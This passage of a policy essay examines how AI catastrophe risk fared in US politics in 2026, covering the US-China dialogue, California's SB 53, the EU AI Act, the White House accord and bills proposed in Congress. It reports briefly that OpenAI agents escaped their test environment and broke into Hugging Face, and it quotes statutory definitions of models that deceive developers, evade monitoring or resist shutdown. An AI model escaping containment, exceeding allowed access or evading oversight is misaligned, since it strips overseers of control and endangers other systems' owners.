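Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. After the second meeting, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on almost everything except the name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the president's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council called it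 the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In 2025, campaigners had asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. If the American usage spreads and the word comes to cover ordinary chatbots, that demand will sound like a ban on software that millions of people use every day.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle cases such as an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing these reports. The channel would therefore need some of the domestic rules that opponents of regulation have resisted in the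 name of competing with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

In November Bessent said the dialogue had been established and he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A day later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the incident channel as proposed. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and added that this had "nothing to do with competition". VOA noted that none of the written statements released after the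 talks mentioned the agreement.

By the end of November the dialogue had produced a spoken understanding about weapons and a plan for a hotline. Neither would limit how fast a company in either country develops AI. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and a tariff truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.

The two governments talked about dangerous AI in the same week that they argued over chips, which is poor evidence that rivalry simply displaced concern about it. But rivalry did limit what they would discuss. They accepted accidents and weapons as subjects, where neither side would lose its place in the race by showing restraint.

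### Replies to the race argument

Advocates of slowing down have attacked every part of the voter's calculation.

Some deny that there is a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this view, China competes hard in chips, robots and useful software but is not pursuing superintelligence or lasting dominance. One reply is that the difference may not matter, because ordinary commercial competition can lead to the same capabilities and a government's intentions can change faster than a rival can respond. The paper's own warning that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold partly supports this reply. The denial is therefore stronger as an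 argument about what American politicians should say than as a guarantee about what China will do.

Others say it makes no difference who wins, a view Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and a Chinese lead is no worse than an American one. This follows if the premise is true. But someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5 percent will still care who is in charge in the other 95 percent of cases, and may think an American laboratory more careful than a Chinese one. The argument also implies that unilateral restraint would achieve little, because k is then close to one.

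A milder reply is that rules do little harm and may even help. *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that China will win only "if no one uses U.S. technology", and that people will not use systems they do not trust. It calls for federal standards before Congress overrides any state law. This answer suits Republican voters because it still appeals to patriotism. Its weakness is that it supports safety tests and protections for children, which can help win the race by making products more trustworthy, but not a pause, which would stop companies from training their next models.

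Supporters of a slowdown can best answer the race argument by proposing that both countries slow down together. They can then accept the argument's logic and use it against unilateral speed as well, much as the freeze movement did when it asked both superpowers to stop. The obvious objection is that China would cheat, and in the America's New Majority Project poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. Supporters answer that frontier training is hard to hide because it needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and that nuclear treaties worked between governments that did not trust each other because inspectors could check compliance. Critics reply that better methods may reduce the computing power required, and that a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. The employees'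 letter of July 2026 called for verification tools for this reason, and the objection has force until those tools exist.

Voters who distrust China may still support talks with it. ARI (2026), a poll of 750 Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 47 percent strongly supported and 30 percent somewhat supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. The group wants such an agreement, and naming the president in the question is a strong cue to Republicans. But that cue may be the most useful part of the result, because a Republican president who negotiates with a rival is harder to call weak than a Democrat who does the same. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with Gorbachev that he would probably have attacked if another president had signed it.

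### The same question in Brussels and Beijing

In the European Union the comparable divide is technological sovereignty, the idea that Europe should not depend on foreign companies for its chips, cloud computing and AI. The idea has become much more prominent since 2024, when the European Commission gained a vice-president whose title includes "tech sovereignty", and it has shifted attention towards building data centres and supporting European AI companies. But it has not come to dominate AI policy. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission justified its proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk uses mainly by the cost to business and the lack of technical standards. Sovereignty can also be used to argue for strict rules as well as against them. Most frontier models come from American companies, so a European politician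 can present a strict rule as standing up to foreigners, which an American politician cannot easily do.

Chinese official texts present the question as one about the right to develop. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control, and it opposed using exclusive groups or technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' development of AI. The second point is aimed at American chip controls. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at a Beijing university whose views are not official, argued in May 2026 for separating the governance of risks from competition over capabilities, and warned that defining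 the relationship as a race would "reinforce division and mistrust". These texts make China look more cooperative than the United States, but China is behind in chips and so has an interest in describing limits on them as the problem.

Reminders of the rivalry may also weaken people's caution in China. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) ran a randomised online experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users of either the competition with the United States over AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users became more willing to share their personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism, according to the researchers. The effect was clearest among men and people with university degrees. Lundgren and Tallberg found that agreement that AI needs regulation was highest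 in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the publics of the two rivals start from a similar wish for rules.

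## What became of the demand to prevent catastrophe

A fear can stay in speeches and polls long after it has stopped influencing policy, so displacement is better judged by what governments require of companies. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had binding rules for the most capable AI models. The US federal government had a one-page voluntary accord and a growing number of bills.

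### From preventing to disclosing

In 2024 California's legislature passed the toughest state bill, SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, it would have required developers of the most powerful models to install shutdown mechanisms and submit to outside audits, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

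Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

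- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Loss of control, the fear that set off the public debate in 2023, is therefore in the statute. In response, the law mostly requires companies to disclose information. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. These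 duties do not give the state the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no inspectors, so compliance depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

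The duty to report accidents is also narrower than it looks. Companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody. The breach might fit another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Whether the breach met those conditions is arguable, so the main American law on the subject may not have required OpenAI to report the event that did most to make the danger visible.

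New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act with a clause barring large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to remove the clause, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and bring the text close to California's. Illinois went a little further in 2026 by adding safety audits.

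The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers must test such models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A code of practice that most of the leading developers have signed lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must always assess. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

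| Measure | Main provision on catastrophic risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 15 days | Binding; fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Binding from January 2027; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | Binding |
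| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | Standards for AI auditors and a state register of them | Voluntary for developers |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Binding; fines up to 3 percent of turnover, and possible recall |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary |

In California and New York, a rule against releasing dangerous models was replaced by one requiring developers to describe the danger. No rival issue caused this change of remedy. Opponents of SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology lobby TechNet, were fighting about the regulation of AI, which Schattschneider would have called a frontal attack. Wiener and the bill's other supporters could also reply that disclosure is a first step. The act notes that further legislation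 may be needed for smaller developers, and its supporters wanted it partly to gather the evidence that Newsom had found missing.

### How the votes moved with the duties

The state Senate first passed SB 53 in May 2025 by 37 to 0, with all ten Republicans in favour, when the bill only protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for universities and small firms. Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports in the Assembly. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly approved the amended bill by 59 to 7, with a few Republicans such as Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez in favour, and the Senate then accepted the changes by 29 to 8.

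The January 2026 version of SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have set up a state commission on AI safety standards. It passed the Senate by 31 to 7. Two Republicans, Brian Dahle and Kelly Seyarto, had voted against it in committee, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By August, the bill no longer included the commission. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Assembly approved the new version by 67 to 6 and the Senate accepted it with no votes against.

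This fits the pseudo-consensus on weak rules that Jacobson and colleagues described. Two bills in one state are a small sample, and California Republicans could oppose either bill without consequence, since Democrats had the votes to pass both.

Lawmakers' arguments stayed strong even as the legal duties weakened. Wiener's office justified SB 53 by citing an expert report on the danger of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". When Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, Sen. Jerry McNerney said that powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity" (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office).

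The law he was praising is much milder than that. It gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Clients may pay these organizations, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, evidence that the system passed an audit is relevant but does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could matter a great deal if another law made audits compulsory, as SB 53 nearly did.

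### The White House accord

The Trump administration came to the issue of dangerous AI models through cybersecurity. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test companies' models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before the public could use them. In August officials met the leading companies at the White House to discuss rules for these models, and kept the rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

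On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work, and a board committee will oversee both.

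*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. It has no legal force, though the signers agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. Even so, Trump, who had called warnings about AI a hoax, signed a text about alignment, the technical term for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

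The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which could get them into legal trouble. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The state legislators who urged the laboratories in September to set a common speed were asking for something competition law may forbid. An older conflict over monopoly and price-fixing thus obstructs the newer one over AI safety, even if nobody argues that AI is safe.

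On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to draft a legal definition of the new term within 60 days. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and three other officials, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

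### Counting attention

It would be useful to know how much time legislators and reporters spend on catastrophe compared with jobs, children, data centres and China, but the figures people usually quote cover AI as a whole. The Cato Institute, for example, counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the last two sessions of the state legislatures. The Policy Agendas Project, which political scientists use to track what Congress discusses, has sorted hearings since 1946 into about 220 subjects. These include computers but not AI catastrophe, so a hearing on it could end up under computers, defence or labour.

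Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes AI bills that members of Congress have introduced or plan to introduce. It lists six under frontier model safety, four under cybersecurity and three under data centres. By this rough count, preventing catastrophe is still on the agenda. However, the law firm chose the bills for corporate clients, and introducing a bill takes little effort.

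Floor votes are scarcer and show a different pattern. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The House had already passed legislation on children's online safety. The frontier bills were still in draft, recently introduced or, in the case of the FRONTIER Act, under revision.

In the summer of 2025 no American state had a law in force on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and the best-known attempt had been vetoed. Eighteen months later three states had enacted such laws, and members of Congress were proposing outright bans. Attention to catastrophe and attention to data centres rose during the same period, so the second did not displace the first, though their proportions are less clear than the trend. This pattern resembles the conflict extension that Layman and colleagues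 found among party activists.

### Attach the cause or keep it separate?

People with a minor cause can join it to a larger one or keep it separate. Schattschneider gave reasons for both. Joining brings hangers-on and a way out of being a permanent minority, but the newcomers may change what the fight is about.

The case for linking the prevention of catastrophe to voters' other concerns is that few voters put AI first. Bernie Sanders has made this link most openly. In an NPR interview described in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats in the new year* (McQue, 2026), he listed people's worries as their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental health and democracy. He did not list extinction, but he wants a ban on developing superintelligence, which people who fear extinction have asked for. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan by opposing a local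 data centre, has likewise called for a pause in AI development. If enough politicians adopt these policies for other reasons, campaigners may get what they want from people who do not share their fear.

SB 53 is evidence that a cause can gain allies without changing its subject. At its first committee hearing in March 2025, the bill had 12 organisations behind it, nearly all from AI research, AI safety or digital rights, and none against. By September it had 48 supporters and 8 opponents. The supporters included the Existential Risk Observatory and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the state's labour federation, the Iron Workers, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Common Sense Media. Yet the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions neither jobs nor children. The newcomers supported the bill without asking for much in return, which is easier when a bill places no burden on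 them and doesn't compete with their own bills.

The European Union went much further in combining catastrophic risk with other issues. Its duties for the most capable models are a few articles in a very long law, most of which concerns uses of AI such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. The European Parliament passed the whole act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main groups of the left and the right. A separate bill on catastrophic risk would probably have been much harder to pass. The drawback is that the act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society, so the officials who enforce it have to divide their effort among dangers of very different sizes.

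Jacobson and colleagues supply the main argument for keeping a cause separate. In their account, the early agreement on AI in the states weakened as the subject became tied to issues that one party already owned, such as jobs and the environment. In an NBC exit poll reported by MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A campaigner who joins AI and data centres gains many Democrats but may lose Republicans who fear AI and dislike the other people in the coalition.

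Brad Carson, who leads the Public First super PACs with the Republican Chris Stewart, shows how easily the subjects of AI safety and data centres merge. He told Miller and colleagues that the appeal of AI safety to voters would force politicians of both parties to take a critical line on technology by 2028. As evidence, he said a senator's defeat proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". That may be true, but those voters had not said anything about safety testing.

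The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was the best-known attempt to avoid partisanship. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and its signers ranged from Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, to Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Its demand was a single sentence calling for a prohibition, but its preamble listed economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction among the concerns that superintelligence raises. This was an effective way to unite people with different concerns, because they could sign for any of these reasons and still support the same prohibition.

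Unlike a public statement, a bill needs sponsors in Congress, who belong to parties. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that the party's first-day agenda "needs to be a pause on advanced AI development", along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Casar reposted it, adding "Yes!" He has also promised to protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which makes the ban part of a left-wing campaign against the rich. A Republican who agreed with Bannon about superintelligence would now have to vote for a bill identified with Sanders.

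Some cross-party efforts exist. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers put their most advanced systems through federal testing before release. The tests would examine loss of control, among other risks. Hawley has since joined Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, on a bill that would let people sue when AI agents hack them. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI got more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to sign a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The campaign kept to that subject, but signing did not commit the parliamentarians to a particular bill.

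For people who want Republican votes, security may be the most useful issue to combine with AI safety. The White House accord, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all deal with cyberattacks, and the first two also name biological and chemical threats. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman from New York, told MeriTalk that protecting Americans while keeping the country's lead in AI should be a bipartisan priority, and he emphasised defending computer systems. But someone who supports AI safety to defend the country will usually also want the country to build the strongest AI first, and will leave the alliance over proposals to slow down.

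The evidence favours campaigns that accept any ally but keep control of the wording of their demand. SB 53 and the October statement both gained support this way. Neither example is conclusive, because the law was mild and the statement was not binding. No coalition has yet had to stay together in support of a binding limit on what companies may train.

### What the incoming Congress has announced

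Several members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 have made catastrophe an explicit part of their plans.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Let the commerce secretary suspend its development or use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Make developers able to shut it down, and let the homeland security secretary order them to |
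| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna (D) | Forbid models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties |
| Six-principle framework | Maria Cantwell (D) | Require enforceable standards, audits before release and incident reports |

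Most of these would do more to stop a dangerous model than SB 53 does, and the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor. Wiener, whose first bill Newsom vetoed, will be in the House, where he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that break them.

It is unclear which systems the bans would cover. According to Crowell & Moring, the Sanders and Casar bill identifies superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a human tries to shut it down. If any one of these is enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face may already qualify, and the bill would ban products already on sale. If a model must have all of them, a company could argue for years that its model lacks one.

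Other subjects are on the same agenda. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) listed data-centre development alongside AI systems in its summary of the party's plans. Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, told McQue that she wants rules on how AI companies use people's data, and party leaders on the tax committees want to tax AI and data centres. Members with limited hearing days will have to choose among these subjects, and their choices will show what Congress cares about better than the number of bills will.

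The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that investigations will come first, because a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the companies "are going to need to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents, including cases of misaligned AI, within 48 hours of detecting them, compared with 15 days in California. As the article describes it, the request covers incidents even if no one is hurt, but the companies can decline it.

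Passing a law will be harder. A bill would face the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto, and Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks, tax them or make them easier to sue. According to the National Law Review, children's online safety and controls on chip exports have the best chance, and comprehensive legislation may be out of reach before the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. After the midterms Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Sanders still thinks Trump can be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".
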